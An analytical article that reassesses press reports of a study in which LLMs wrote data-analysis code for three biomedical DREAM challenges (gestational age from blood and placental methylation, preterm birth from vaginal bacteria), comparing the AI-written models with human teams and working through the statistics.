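ScienceBlog's *With Right Prompts, AI Can Analyze Big Data Accurately* reported that half of the AI models "fell flat". That is correct for these eight systems, but it doesn't show that half of all AI systems would fail at such work, because the proportion depends on which systems the researchers chose. They tested four large online models and four small local ones, and the four local ones failed completely. With a different mix, the number of complete failures might have been anywhere from zero to eight.

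Even for these systems, "half" only loosely describes what a user would have experienced. Somebody who picked a system, a language and a task at random would have had about a one in three chance of getting a working model. With R and one of the four online systems, the chance would have been seven in eight.

The figure is also out of date. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave eight current LLMs the questions behind 25 newly published biomedical studies. The LLMs worked as agents and had to find and download the public data themselves, the step at which every Python program failed on the blood task. To pass, an agent had to arrive at the published finding, which is harder than writing code that runs. The best models passed about 95% of the tasks, and the weakest, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, passed 56%. Guessing helped with some of those passes, since the Qwen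 model passed 24% of the tasks without any data. But none of the eight came close to failing completely, and one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, did better than one of the closed models.

A different version of the claim is wrong even for the original eight systems. Gadye, in the UCSF news account, writes at one point that four of the eight tools produced usable code, which is right, and at another that four produced models that performed as well as those of the DREAM teams. EARA, the European Animal Research Association, repeated the second version, saying that four of the eight chatbots predicted birth dates as well as data scientists did. (None of the four tasks was to predict a birth date.)

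Each of the four systems completed at least one task. Gemini never produced a working model of gestational age, so it can't be compared with the human teams on those two tasks. The study compares the teams with only the best AI-written model on each task, and no single system produced all of those models. Live Science credited o3-mini with beating the human teams on the placenta task, but the programs that did so came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

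The study has no human completion rate to compare with the LLMs' 21 out of 64. The median team is the middle one among those that submitted predictions, so a team that signed up but never got its code to work would not appear in the ranking. Gadye writes that most of the more than 100 groups in the bacterial contest built a model within the three months allowed, which implies that some did not.

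## Gestational age from blood: level with the median team

The three working programs for the blood task, written by o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, all had an RMSE of 5.4 weeks, the same as the median team. The top team reached 4.5 weeks. Matching the median is a decent result for a page of code written in one go, since the human teams had almost three months and could see their test scores along the way. However, an error of this size is far too large to be useful for dating a pregnancy.

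### The 2019 contest

The blood came from a study of pregnant women in Detroit, most of them African American, who gave samples at prenatal visits about every four weeks until delivery. Tarca and colleagues measured gene activity in 703 samples from 133 of these women and added 32 publicly available samples from 16 normal pregnancies in the same population.

More than half of the 149 pregnancies in the data were complicated. Spontaneous preterm birth ended 71 of them, and in another 13 doctors delivered the baby before 34 weeks because of preeclampsia. Tarca and colleagues think these cases made the contest's models look less accurate than they would be among ordinary patients, because illness and early labour also change gene activity. Their results only weakly support this, since the winning model's errors were about as large in normal pregnancies as in complicated ones.

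The laboratory measured gene activity with microarrays, chips covered in short strands of DNA that each match part of a known gene. Genetic material prepared from the blood sticks to the matching strands, and the brightness of each spot on the chip shows how active that gene was. The laboratory ran the chips in several batches. Batches tend to differ slightly for reasons unrelated to pregnancy, and a model can end up basing its predictions on those differences.

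The organisers withheld the test answers, the women's diagnoses and any indication of which samples came from the same woman. They put all 32 public samples in the training set so that nobody could look up test answers. Of the 87 teams that submitted predictions, 37 described their methods in enough detail to enter the final ranking.

Bálint Ármin Pataki and István Csabai, from a physics department at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, won. They dropped outlying samples and rescaled each gene separately within each batch. Then they scored each gene by how much it contributed to the main patterns of variation across the training samples, and kept about 6,000. They chose that number by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a model to part of the training set and checking it on the rest. Finally, they fitted a ridge regression in Python. Every LLM failed this task in Python.

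The winning predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual gestational ages. They were too high by 3.7 weeks on average in the first trimester and too low by 2 weeks in the third, with little bias in the second. Tarca and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger number of second-trimester samples in the training set. Some of the bias would occur even without that imbalance. When the measurements don't determine gestational age precisely, predictions that keep squared errors small lie near the average, so they are too high for very early samples and too low for very late ones.

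The win was probably not luck. When the organisers recalculated the ranking on 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test set, the winners beat the second-placed team more than three times as often as they lost to it.

### How good is 5.4 weeks?

The best AI-written model had an RMSE of 5.42 weeks, practically equal to the median team's 5.4 weeks reported by Sarwal and colleagues. The top team's RMSE was 0.9 weeks lower, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

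The baseline for these numbers is the RMSE from always guessing the average gestational age, which equals the standard deviation of the ages in the test set. The winning model's results allow an estimate of it, because for a well-calibrated model

$$\text{RMSE} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual ages. With an RMSE of 4.5 and a correlation of 0.83, the standard deviation comes out at 8.1 weeks. If the model is less than perfectly calibrated, the true figure is a little lower, so 8 weeks is a fair estimate.

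Always guessing the average would therefore give an RMSE of about 8 weeks. The AI-written models and the median team cut that by about a third, and the top team cut it by 44%. So the AI-written models did find a real signal in the blood, and their improvement over guessing the average was about three-quarters of the top team's.

An RMSE of 5.42 weeks is still a very large error for a single pregnancy. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 15% of predictions fall within a week of the true gestational age, and 5% miss by more than 10 weeks. A woman with a predicted gestational age of 30 weeks could be anywhere from 19 weeks to full term. A doctor deciding whether to give corticosteroids or magnesium sulfate would learn very little from that prediction. The top team's model would not help much more, because about 18% of its predictions would fall within a week.

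Errors in the reference dates explain almost none of this. In the Detroit study, 70% of the women had their first ultrasound before 14 weeks and 95% before 20 weeks, and the researchers used the scan date whenever it differed from the menstrual date by more than seven days. Even if the reference dates were typically off by a week, and those errors were independent of the model's, removing them would lower the AI-written model's RMSE only from 5.42 to about 5.33.

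### Where the top team gained its lead

Sarwal and colleagues do not name the methods behind the three blood models in their article. Because the GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 programs made identical predictions on all the test samples, they almost certainly prepared the data in the same way and fit the same kind of model with equivalent settings. If the method uses random numbers, as a random forest does, they would normally need the same random seed as well. The simplest explanation is that both programs called a popular R package with its default settings. Ridge regression or a close relative would be consistent with this, as would several other methods.

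The winners used ridge regression, a common choice among the top 20 teams, so an unusual model can't explain their lead. The other common choices were neural networks, random forests and LASSO (a relative of ridge regression that sets many weights to exactly zero). To pick genes, some teams ranked them one at a time, some combined them into composite variables, and some took them from earlier publications.

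Data preparation is the most likely source of the lead, though this is a guess. The LLMs never saw the data, so they could not have noticed an odd sample, and they would have had to think of the batches without being prompted.

After the contest, Tarca and colleagues built a much smaller model from 249 genes. They knew which samples came from the same woman, so they could pick genes that changed consistently within pregnancies. The contest teams did not have this information. The model's RMSE was 5.1 weeks, better than the AI-written models but worse than the winners, who had worked with the full set of genes.

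### Identical models and the loss of diversity

Sarwal and colleagues worry that LLMs with similar training may settle on the same few methods. Contestants who relied on them in contests like this one would then submit the same model, the ranking would fill with ties, and the organisers would learn less about the question. Sarwal and colleagues cite the blood task as an example, because three models reached the same accuracy on it.

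The example is slightly weaker than it sounds, because only GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 produced the same predictions. Those from o3-mini-high were different but happened to score the same. Contest organizers could break that tie by scoring to another decimal place, and they would still have two models to learn from.

Variety among entries is useful beyond the ranking because one team's idea can improve another's method. The 2019 contest had a second part, on predicting preterm birth, in which the winners used 50 genes or proteins from each woman's latest sample, while the runner-up used the last two samples. The organisers took the runner-up's idea and added the earlier sample to the winners' method, which improved it slightly. Doubling the number of molecules from the latest sample made it worse.

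Different models are also worth more in combination. Take *k* unbiased models that each have an RMSE of σ, and suppose the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their predictions has an RMSE of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

If three models each had an RMSE of 5.4 weeks and their errors had a correlation of 0.7, averaging their predictions would reduce the RMSE to 4.8 weeks, not far from the top team's. Averaging three copies of one model would leave the RMSE at 5.4 weeks, because their errors have a correlation of 1.

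The repeat runs of o3-mini-high suggest that such a pile-up would be partial, because the same prompt did not always lead to the same type of model. However, LLMs from competing companies can produce the same model, and on each of the four tasks at least two programs made identical predictions. If everyone in a contest submitted an LLM's first answer, the entries would probably form clumps of duplicates, with some variety between the clumps.

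Real contestants would add variety by rewording prompts, asking for alternatives and editing the code. People without LLMs also use a small set of methods, as the top 20 teams did. An LLM's first answer is most likely to leave out the less obvious steps outside the model itself, such as choosing genes from the literature or treating batches separately. Those kinds of steps may have decided the winner in 2019.

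Sarwal and colleagues also count uniformity as an advantage, because standardised code is easier to reproduce and check. Uniformity can help a hospital that runs the same analysis every week and still be a drawback in a contest meant to find new ideas. Contest organisers could reduce the problem by publishing an LLM's model at the start and making its score the one to beat, so that a copy would earn no credit.

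### Comparison with ultrasound

Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, tested ultrasound dating in 285 women in London. Two experienced sonographers independently measured each fetus from crown to rump, the standard method in early pregnancy. The average error of a single measurement was 0.8 days. An AI system that analysed the live scan, without anyone lining up a particular view, differed from the sonographers' estimate by 2.1 days on average, or 1.8 days after allowing for the sonographers' errors. It typically took 23 seconds.

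The figure of 0.8 days somewhat overstates ultrasound's accuracy. It reflects how well repeated measurements agree and does not account for differences in size between fetuses of the same age. The women were also all between 11 and 14 weeks pregnant, with a standard deviation of only 3.3 days, so guessing the average would have worked far better in this group than in the blood data.

A fairer comparison covers a wider stretch of pregnancy. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports a 2026 test by Angelica Willis of Google Research and colleagues on 385 women in Chicago and Nairobi who were 16 to 36 weeks pregnant. People with no ultrasound experience swept the probe across the abdomen, and an AI system estimated gestational age from the recordings. Its average error was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 days for standard clinical assessment.

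The blood models' RMSEs must be converted to average errors before they can be compared with these figures. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average error is about 0.8 times the RMSE.

| Method | Stage of pregnancy | Average error (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Crown-to-rump measurement by sonographers | 11–13 weeks | 0.8 |
| AI on untargeted ultrasound | 11–13 weeks | 1.8 |
| AI on ultrasound by novices | 16–36 weeks | 4.2 |
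| Standard clinical assessment | 16–36 weeks | 4.5 |
| Blood, top team | First trimester to delivery | about 25 |
| Blood, best AI-written model | First trimester to delivery | about 30 |

The best AI-written blood model's error is therefore roughly seven times that of standard assessment in mid and late pregnancy. The clinical figure is also hard to reconcile with the remark by Sarwal and colleagues that ultrasound is often off by several weeks.

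Other blood models also have errors of weeks. *Multiomic signals associated with maternal epidemiological factors contributing to preterm birth* used proteins, fats and other small molecules to predict the time left until delivery, with an RMSE of 3.7 weeks. This is lower than the top team's 4.5, but the correlation was only 0.65. By the same formula as before, always guessing the average would have given an RMSE of about 4.9 weeks, so the model reduced the error by only about a quarter.

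Tarca and colleagues report one result in which predictions from blood came close to the clinical standard. Their model used third-trimester samples and predicted the delivery date to within a week for 45% of women who went into labour at term, compared with 55% for the usual due date. But the 45% is only five of 11 women, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 77%.

One reason to develop a blood test was to date pregnancies more cheaply where ultrasound is hard to get. AI-assisted scanning weakens that case because it addresses the shortage of trained sonographers and already dates pregnancies to within days. Tarca and colleagues also used the blood task to check that their measurements could track pregnancy at all before they turned to the harder problem of predicting preterm birth.

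## Gestational age from the placenta: the task where AI beat the top team

The best AI-written models for the placenta task had an RMSE of 1.12 weeks, compared with 1.24 weeks for the top team and 2.5 weeks for the median team. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 each produced one of these models, using Python to fit a ridge regression, the type of model that had won the blood contest. The models' lead over the top team is less than a day, and the evidence for it is fairly weak.

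### The 2024 Placental Clock challenge

The contest aimed to improve on two existing clocks. Mayne and colleagues published the first in 2017. According to *Using epigenetic clocks in environmental epigenetics*, they had 170 placental samples from all stages of pregnancy, and their clock uses 62 methylation sites. Lee, Choufani and colleagues (2019), in *Placental epigenetic clocks*, had 1,102 training samples, and their main clock uses 558 of 441,870 sites. They tested both clocks on 187 other placentas. Half of the estimates from their own clock were within 0.96 weeks of the recorded age, compared with 2.63 weeks for Mayne's.

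These figures are median errors, although DREAM Challenges called them mean errors when it announced the contest. A few very bad predictions barely affect a median. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median of 0.96 weeks corresponds to a mean of about 1.1 weeks and an RMSE of about 1.4 weeks.

Mayne's clock also gave estimates that were too low for placentas from women with preeclampsia and too high for those from women with gestational diabetes. Researchers studying how these diseases affect placental ageing couldn't tell whether such a result came from biology or from a fault in the clock. Lee and colleagues therefore trained their main clock on complicated pregnancies as well as normal ones.

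*Placental epigenetic clocks derived from crowdsourcing* reports that the organisers of the 2024 contest gathered 1,842 methylation profiles that earlier studies had made public. According to the winning team's preprint, *rplec*, 1,742 of these were for training and 100 were for validation. For the test set, the organisers made new measurements on 384 placentas from normal and complicated pregnancies.

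DREAM Challenges had hoped that a newer chip, which reads about 850,000 sites, would make the clocks more accurate. But 930 of the 1,842 public samples came from an older chip with roughly half as many sites. The winners used only sites that both chips read. The LLMs' programs used a table of about 360,000 measurements that was probably limited to shared sites as well, so the newer chip's extra sites seem not to have contributed to either result.

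### What the scores mean in practice

| Model | RMSE (weeks) | Predictions within a week, if errors follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI-written model | 1.12 | 63% |
| Top team | 1.24 | 58% |
| Median team | 2.5 | 31% |

On 384 placentas, the difference between 63% and 58% is about 19 placentas.

The gap between the top and median teams is much wider here than on the blood task, and the median may be a low bar. The five-year-old published clock by Lee and colleagues has an estimated RMSE of about 1.4 weeks, which would have put it well ahead of the median team. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that beating the median was less of an achievement on this task than it appears.

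Sarwal and colleagues describe the GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 programs as different versions of ridge regression, but the two programs made identical predictions, so they are effectively one model and count as a single win over the top team.

The choice of language also mattered. Neither GPT-4o nor DeepSeek R1 earned the accuracy point for its R program on this task. By the scoring rule, their R models were more than 0.1 weeks worse than the best one, which would wipe out most or all of the lead over the top team. (o3-mini-high did earn the point, in both languages. By the same rule its models would also be slightly ahead of the top team, but Sarwal and colleagues name only the other two as having beaten it.)

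### How ridge regression works

A linear model of gestational age gives every methylation site a weight, multiplies each measurement by its weight and adds up the results. With about 360,000 weights and 2,000 samples, endless combinations of weights reproduce the training ages exactly. Ridge regression chooses among them by charging for large weights. It finds the weights β that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{p}x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j^2$$

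Here *y* is the actual gestational age, *x* is a methylation measurement, *n* is the number of samples and *p* is the number of sites. The first part is the sum of squared errors on the training set, and the second is the penalty on the weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the weights are unrestricted. A very high λ keeps all the weights close to zero, so every prediction is close to the average age. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation.

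After subtracting the averages from the ages and measurements, which removes β₀, the textbook solution is

$$\beta=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where *X* is the table of measurements, with a row for each sample, and *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The matrix inside the brackets has a row and a column for every site. With 360,000 sites it holds 130 billion numbers, which take up about a terabyte, four times the memory of the server that ran the programs.

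The same weights also come out of a much smaller calculation:

$$\beta=X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

This matrix has a row and a column for every sample. With 2,000 samples it holds 4 million numbers and takes up 32 MB.

The shortcut works because the best weights are always a mixture of the training samples' measurements. Any other component would add to the penalty without changing any training prediction, so the best weights don't include one. The program therefore needs to find only one number per sample, the amount of that sample in the mixture.

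This invented example has two placentas and three sites. Measurements are relative to a reference level, and ages are in weeks past 30.

| Placenta | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Weeks past 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights (8, 0, 0) and (0, 8, −8) both reproduce the two ages exactly, so the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. For a new placenta with a raised level at site 3 only, the first set predicts 30 weeks and the second predicts 22.

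Ridge regression with λ = 1 starts by comparing the placentas with each other. Multiplying A's measurements by themselves and adding them up gives 2, doing the same for B also gives 2, and multiplying A's by B's gives 1. Adding λ to the first two numbers turns each 2 into a 3, which leaves two equations for the amounts *a* and *b* of each placenta in the mixture:

$$3a+b=8,\qquad a+3b=0$$

The solution is *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, so the weights are three times A's measurements minus B's, or (3, 2, −1). The model predicts 35 weeks for A, whose true age was 38 weeks, and 31 weeks for B, whose true age was 30. Its squared errors add up to 10 and its squared weights to 14, for a total of 24. The two exact solutions have no errors, but their squared weights add up to 64 and 128.

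Just as three sites needed only two equations, 360,000 sites need only about 2,000. Most of the remaining work is comparing every pair of samples across all the sites, which takes about 0.7 trillion multiplications. A server like the one in the study can do that in minutes, although the LLMs' programs took a few hours in total. Scikit-learn, Python's most popular machine learning library, automatically switches to the smaller calculation when sites outnumber samples, so an LLM's code can benefit from the shortcut without implementing it.

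### The winning human model

Herdiantri Sufriyana and Emily Chia-Yu Su won the contest with a three-stage model. The first stage, trained only on normal placentas, estimates gestational age. The second estimates the first stage's error in pregnancies with conditions that tend to cause early delivery. The third corrects the remaining error based on the age the earlier stages estimated. The model needs measurements from 10,433 sites.

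The second stage required clinical information, such as which complication a woman had. The organisers didn't provide it, but it was publicly available for the training samples. Sarwal and colleagues note that their prompts did not mention it, so the LLMs' programs used only methylation data.

Sarwal and colleagues describe the stages as random forests. In *rplec*, the winners instead report using "elastic regression" and a test RMSE of 1.245 weeks, which matches the top team's score. In a later version of the abstract, they say they reduced the finished model to "a simple additive operation". That is easy with a linear model and normally impossible with a random forest, so the winners' account is probably right. If so, the top team and the LLMs used closely related methods and differed mainly in the stages and the number of sites.

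Elastic regression, usually known as the elastic net, is a blend of ridge regression and LASSO. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{p}x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j^2\Big)$$

Setting α to 0 gives ridge regression, and setting it to 1 gives LASSO. Ridge regression penalizes squared weights, which hardly affects weights that are already small, so nearly every site keeps some influence. LASSO penalizes absolute weights, which shrinks small weights as strongly as large ones and sets the weights of weak sites to exactly zero. Lee and colleagues used the elastic net to select their 558 sites.

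Another team in the contest combined the elastic net with a large reduction in the number of sites. Van Bömmel, Patel and Hoffmann (2025), in *Gestational Age prediction using CpG clusters in regularized regression*, picked sites whose methylation rises or falls with gestational age, grouped those with similar patterns, and used the median of each group as a single measurement. Their first version used 434 sites in 176 groups. Its RMSE was 2.65 weeks on the 1,742 training samples, a different set from the one that decided the contest.

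### Why a single ridge regression may have been enough

Ridge regression suits data in which many measurements each carry a little information, and placental methylation seems to be like that. Lee and colleagues found 10,827 sites whose methylation was associated with gestational age at a very strict significance threshold. Suppose 100 sites each gave an estimate that was typically off by 10 weeks. If their errors were independent, averaging all 100 would reduce the typical error to 1 week, while averaging only 25 would reduce it to 2 weeks. Real sites share some of their errors, so the gain is smaller, but a model that drops most of the useful sites is still likely to lose some accuracy.

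Picking sites is also unstable when many of them carry nearly the same information. When van Bömmel and colleagues removed some outlying samples and repeated their selection, they got 473 sites, only 248 of which were among the original 434. *Navigating the epigenetic landscape of gestational age* reports the same pattern across published clocks, which often perform about equally well with few sites in common. Ridge regression avoids choosing among similar sites by spreading the weight over all of them.

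The same review reports that methylation at several sites changes almost linearly as pregnancy advances. If so, a more flexible model would add little. Van Bömmel and colleagues tried a Gaussian process, which can follow curves, and it did worse than their elastic net.

Predicting in stages may also have made the winners' model less accurate. Its first stage was trained only on normal placentas, while the ridge regression could use every training sample. The second stage was trained using the diagnoses of the training samples, but the winners had no diagnoses for the test samples, so the model had to estimate each correction from methylation alone. Errors in those estimates carry over into the final predictions.

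All of this is after-the-fact guesswork, and simple methods didn't guarantee a good score. An easy test would be to fit a single ridge regression to the winners' 10,433 sites. If its RMSE stayed near 1.12 weeks, the stages probably raised the winners' error. If it rose to about 1.24, dropping sites was the more likely cause.

### How strong is the win?

The comparison was fairer on this task than on the others, because neither side saw any test results before finishing. The winners did have the 100 validation samples, on which their model also came first, and they used clinical information that the LLMs' programs lacked. A one-page program that matches a specialist team under these conditions is impressive.

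The organisers' own work also suggests that the top team's score was hard to beat. *Placental DNA methylation in normal and complicated pregnancies* reports that the clock they built after the contest had a mean error of 1.04 weeks, slightly worse than the winning entry's 0.99 weeks. An RMSE of 1.12 weeks corresponds to a mean error of about 0.89 weeks if the errors follow a bell curve.

AI's lead over the top team is only 0.12 weeks, or about 20 hours, and its p-value of 0.02 is not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

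A rough calculation can show whether the RMSEs themselves, which the published test did not compare, differ by more than chance. For errors that follow a bell curve, the standard error of an RMSE is

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

With 384 placentas, the standard error of the RMSE is 0.040 weeks for the AI-written model and 0.045 for the top team's. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the difference of 0.12 weeks would be about two standard errors, which puts the p-value right around the usual threshold of 0.05. The models probably misjudge many of the same placentas in the same direction, which makes a difference this large less likely to arise by chance. A handful of very large errors would make it more likely. The RMSEs therefore give about the same moderate evidence as the published test that the AI-written model is more accurate.

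The result is good evidence that an AI-written model can match the best human entry on this task, but only weak evidence that it is better.

### What placental clocks are for

Laboratories normally get placental tissue only after delivery, which is too late for a placental clock to forecast preterm birth. In *Longitudinal maternal glycemia during pregnancy and placental epigenetic age acceleration*, for example, staff took small biopsies within an hour of the birth. Doctors can sample the placenta during pregnancy for genetic testing, but the procedure is invasive and carries a small risk of miscarriage, which makes it a poor way to check gestational age.

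A clock could still help establish how mature a newborn is. Lee and colleagues suggest this for babies whose mothers had no early ultrasound, and for small babies who might be either premature or growth-restricted. But a clinic without ultrasound is unlikely to have a methylation laboratory.

The clock is mainly used to study placental ageing. Researchers fit a line relating the clock's estimates to actual gestational ages, then measure how far each placenta lies from it. A placenta above the line looks older than others of the same gestational age, which researchers call age acceleration. They have looked for links between acceleration and exposure to metals and the mother's blood sugar. *Association between placental epigenetic age acceleration and early postnatal growth patterns* (Patel, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a link with the baby's growth after birth.

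In the 2024 contest's test set, each week of accelerated placental ageing, as measured by the organisers' post-contest clock, was associated with a birthweight about 10 percentiles lower among boys born at term. Among preterm babies of both sexes, however, those with older-looking placentas were less likely to be small for their gestational age. These associations don't establish that placental ageing changes a baby's growth.

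The clock's ordinary error is about one week, so an acceleration of one week in a single placenta means little. *rplec* proposes using the winning model to assess individual placentas in clinics, which therefore seems premature. Averages over groups are more reliable. *The impact of metformin on placental ageing in humans and mice* compared placentas from 51 women with obesity who had taken the diabetes drug metformin in a randomised trial with placentas from 52 who had taken a placebo. It found no difference in predicted age. If acceleration varies by about a week from one woman to the next, a trial of that size would reliably detect only an average difference of more than half a week.

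Clocks can also be much less accurate in the groups that matter most to researchers. *Prenatal Exposure to Metals Is Associated with Placental Decelerated Epigenetic Gestational Age* applied the clock by Lee and colleagues to extremely preterm births. The median error was 2.04 weeks, more than twice that in the original test. The winners of the 2024 contest report an RMSE of 0.56 weeks for preterm samples, compared with 1.70 for Lee's clock and 4.02 for Mayne's. They couldn't run this comparison on the hidden test set, so it may include public samples their model had trained on.

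Systematic errors are a bigger problem for this research than random ones. A clock whose estimates are skewed towards the middle of the range, as the winning blood model's were, makes early placentas look too old. Women with severe preeclampsia often have to deliver early, so their placentas would seem to have aged too fast even if the disease had no such effect. The contest's organisers concluded that the accelerated ageing previously reported in preterm preeclampsia was probably an artefact of the models. The new clocks, which are less biased early and late in pregnancy, did not support those earlier reports.

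A lower RMSE isn't always better for studying ageing, because the RMSE counts every departure from the actual gestational age as an error, and some of those departures are the abnormal ageing that researchers hope to find. A clock with no error would show no accelerated ageing in any placenta. Lee and colleagues also point out that preeclampsia both changes methylation and leads to earlier delivery, so a model may lower its RMSE by treating signs of the disease as signs of a lower gestational age. A ridge regression with 360,000 sites and no diagnoses has nothing to prevent this, whereas the winners fitted their first stage to normal placentas only. Sarwal and colleagues judged the AI-written model by the size of its errors. Before using it to study disease, a researcher would also have to check that those errors don't depend on gestational age or the mother's diagnosis.

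## Preterm birth from vaginal bacteria: near the median team and close to guessing

The best AI-written models had an AUROC of 0.57 on the preterm task and 0.59 on the early preterm task. The median team scored 0.58 on both. The best AI-written models therefore did about as well as a typical team, but both did little better than guessing, which would score 0.5. The top teams did better, especially on the early preterm task, and they had data that the LLMs' programs lacked.

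### The 2022 contest

The microbiome contest ran from July 5 to September 16, 2022. Golob and colleagues took the training data from nine published studies and the test data from two unpublished ones.

| Data | Women | Samples | Preterm | Early preterm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, nine studies | 1,268 | 3,578 | 417 | 170 |
| Test, Wayne State University | 60 | 159 | 20 | 5 |
| Test, Stanford University | 88 | 172 | 40 | 8 |

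The preterm count includes the early preterm births. In the test data, 60 of 148 women delivered preterm, about four times the usual share, because both universities chose to include many preterm cases. The high share doesn't bias the AUROC, but the choice of the other women might. In Wayne State's data, the preterm births were all spontaneous, and the comparison group all delivered between 38 and 42 weeks without complications. Clinics also see women who fall between these two groups and are harder to classify.

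The training data were messier because many of the preterm births had no record of whether labour had started by itself or doctors had delivered the baby early. Vaginal bacteria are unlikely to predict a delivery that doctors bring forward because of preeclampsia, so some of the training cases probably had nothing to do with bacteria.

For the early preterm task, the organisers limited the test samples to those from week 28 or earlier. A sample from week 33 would have revealed the answer, because a woman still pregnant then cannot deliver before 32 weeks.

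### Making data from different laboratories comparable

All nine training studies sequenced the same bacterial gene, 16S rRNA, but not all sequenced the same stretch of it. Two stretches from one bacterium can have entirely different sequences, so a program that compared the raw sequences would treat them as coming from different organisms.

Golob and colleagues solved this with a tool called MaLiAmPi, which compares sequences by their position on a family tree. It works in five steps:

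1. It cleans up each study's raw data into a list of distinct short sequences.
2. For each short sequence, it looks up about ten full-length versions of the gene that match it in a public database.
3. It builds one family tree from all the full-length genes.
4. It places every short sequence on the branch where it fits best.
5. It groups sequences that lie close together on the tree into "phylotypes", which can be narrow (roughly a species) or broad.

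Different stretches of DNA from the same bacterium should sit close together on the tree and so fall in the same phylotype. The tool also worked for the test data, which arrived after the organisers had released the training set. More than 99% of the test sequences belonged to a phylotype already present in the training studies. Species names would have been less reliable, because the names in databases are often wrong and the studies shared few of the rarer ones.

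The result still had flaws. In one study, which used an older sequencing technology, estimated bacterial diversity remained about ten times higher than normal.

Merging studies carelessly can reverse a finding. *Meta-analysis reveals the vaginal microbiome is a better predictor* (Huang, Gin and colleagues, 2023) combined 12 datasets. *Gardnerella*, a bacterium common in vaginal infections, was more common in women who delivered preterm when the analysis allowed each dataset its own detection rate, but appeared less common in those women when the 12 datasets were treated as one. Three of the datasets came from laboratories whose method tends to miss *Gardnerella*, and one of these consisted mostly of preterm births.

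### What the best teams used

The contest teams received tables listing each sample's phylotypes at three levels of detail, its named species and genera, and seven measures of its diversity (how many kinds of bacteria it contains and how evenly they are mixed). Another table assigned each sample to a "community state type", which depends mainly on which *Lactobacillus* species dominates, if any does. Teams also knew the week of pregnancy when each sample was taken and, for many women, their age and race.

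A team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison won the preterm task with LightGBM, a program that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model used 1,991 measurements per sample. The team trained a second version only on the study with by far the most sequences per sample, and blended the two.

The Wisconsin model made a prediction for each sample and then averaged a woman's predictions, giving more weight to later samples. For a woman with samples from weeks 12, 20 and 28, the weights are 12/60, 20/60 and 28/60, so the last sample counts for almost half.

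The winner of the early preterm task, from Stephen Techtmann's laboratory at Michigan Technological University, used a much simpler method. The team fitted a random forest with scikit-learn's default settings, without tuning it or selecting measurements. The runner-up, KBJ, selected measurements carefully and combined five types of model, but scored 0.84, slightly below the winner's 0.87.

After the contest, the organisers averaged the predictions of the strongest entries, which raised the AUROC a little, to 0.74 on the preterm task and 0.91 on the early preterm task.

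### How close to guessing

These are the scores that Sarwal and colleagues report. The p-values compare the best AI-written model with the top team.

| Task | Best AI-written model | Median team | Top team | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Early preterm | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.008 |

On the preterm task, the best AI-written model ranks a preterm case above a term case 57 times out of 100, so the odds of a correct ranking are about 4 to 3. On the early preterm task, the odds are about 3 to 2. The top teams' odds are about 2 to 1 on the preterm task and more than 11 to 1 on the early preterm task.

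Suppose 100 of 1,000 women will deliver preterm, and a doctor accepts false alarms for 180 of the other 900. Flagging women at random would catch 20 of the 100 preterm births. If risk scores follow bell curves of equal width for women who deliver preterm and women who don't, the best AI-written model would catch about 28 and the top team's model about 43. A woman flagged by the AI-written model would have a 13% risk of delivering preterm, up from 10% before the test.

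This small advantage may be due to chance. Random scores would reach 0.57 on the preterm task about one time in 13, and 0.59 on the early preterm task about one time in seven.

The same doubt applies to the median team, because the best of five random entries would score about 0.56 on average on the preterm task. Matching the median therefore shows much less here than on the blood task, where the median team clearly beat guessing.

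### Why p = 0.08 is not a tie

The top team's lead over the best AI-written model on the preterm task was not statistically significant, but the test set is too small to show that the two performed equally well.

For an AUROC of *A*, with *m* cases and *n* non-cases, a common approximation of the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right)+(n-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{mn}}$$

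Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a rough 95% confidence interval. The intervals below assume that Sarwal and colleagues tested the models on all 148 women.

| Task | Model | AUROC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm | Best AI-written | 0.57 | 0.48–0.66 |
| Preterm | Top team | 0.68 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Early preterm | Best AI-written | 0.59 | 0.42–0.76 |
| Early preterm | Top team | 0.92 | 0.82–1.00 |

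Both intervals for the AI-written models include 0.5, and neither interval for the top teams does.

The difference of 0.11 between the two models, with a p-value of 0.08, implies a standard error of about 0.063, so the 95% interval for the top team's lead runs from about −0.01 to 0.23. The models are about equally good at the low end of that range, while at the high end the AI-written model is guessing and the top team's is moderately useful. The data fit a substantial lead for the human team much better than they fit a tie.

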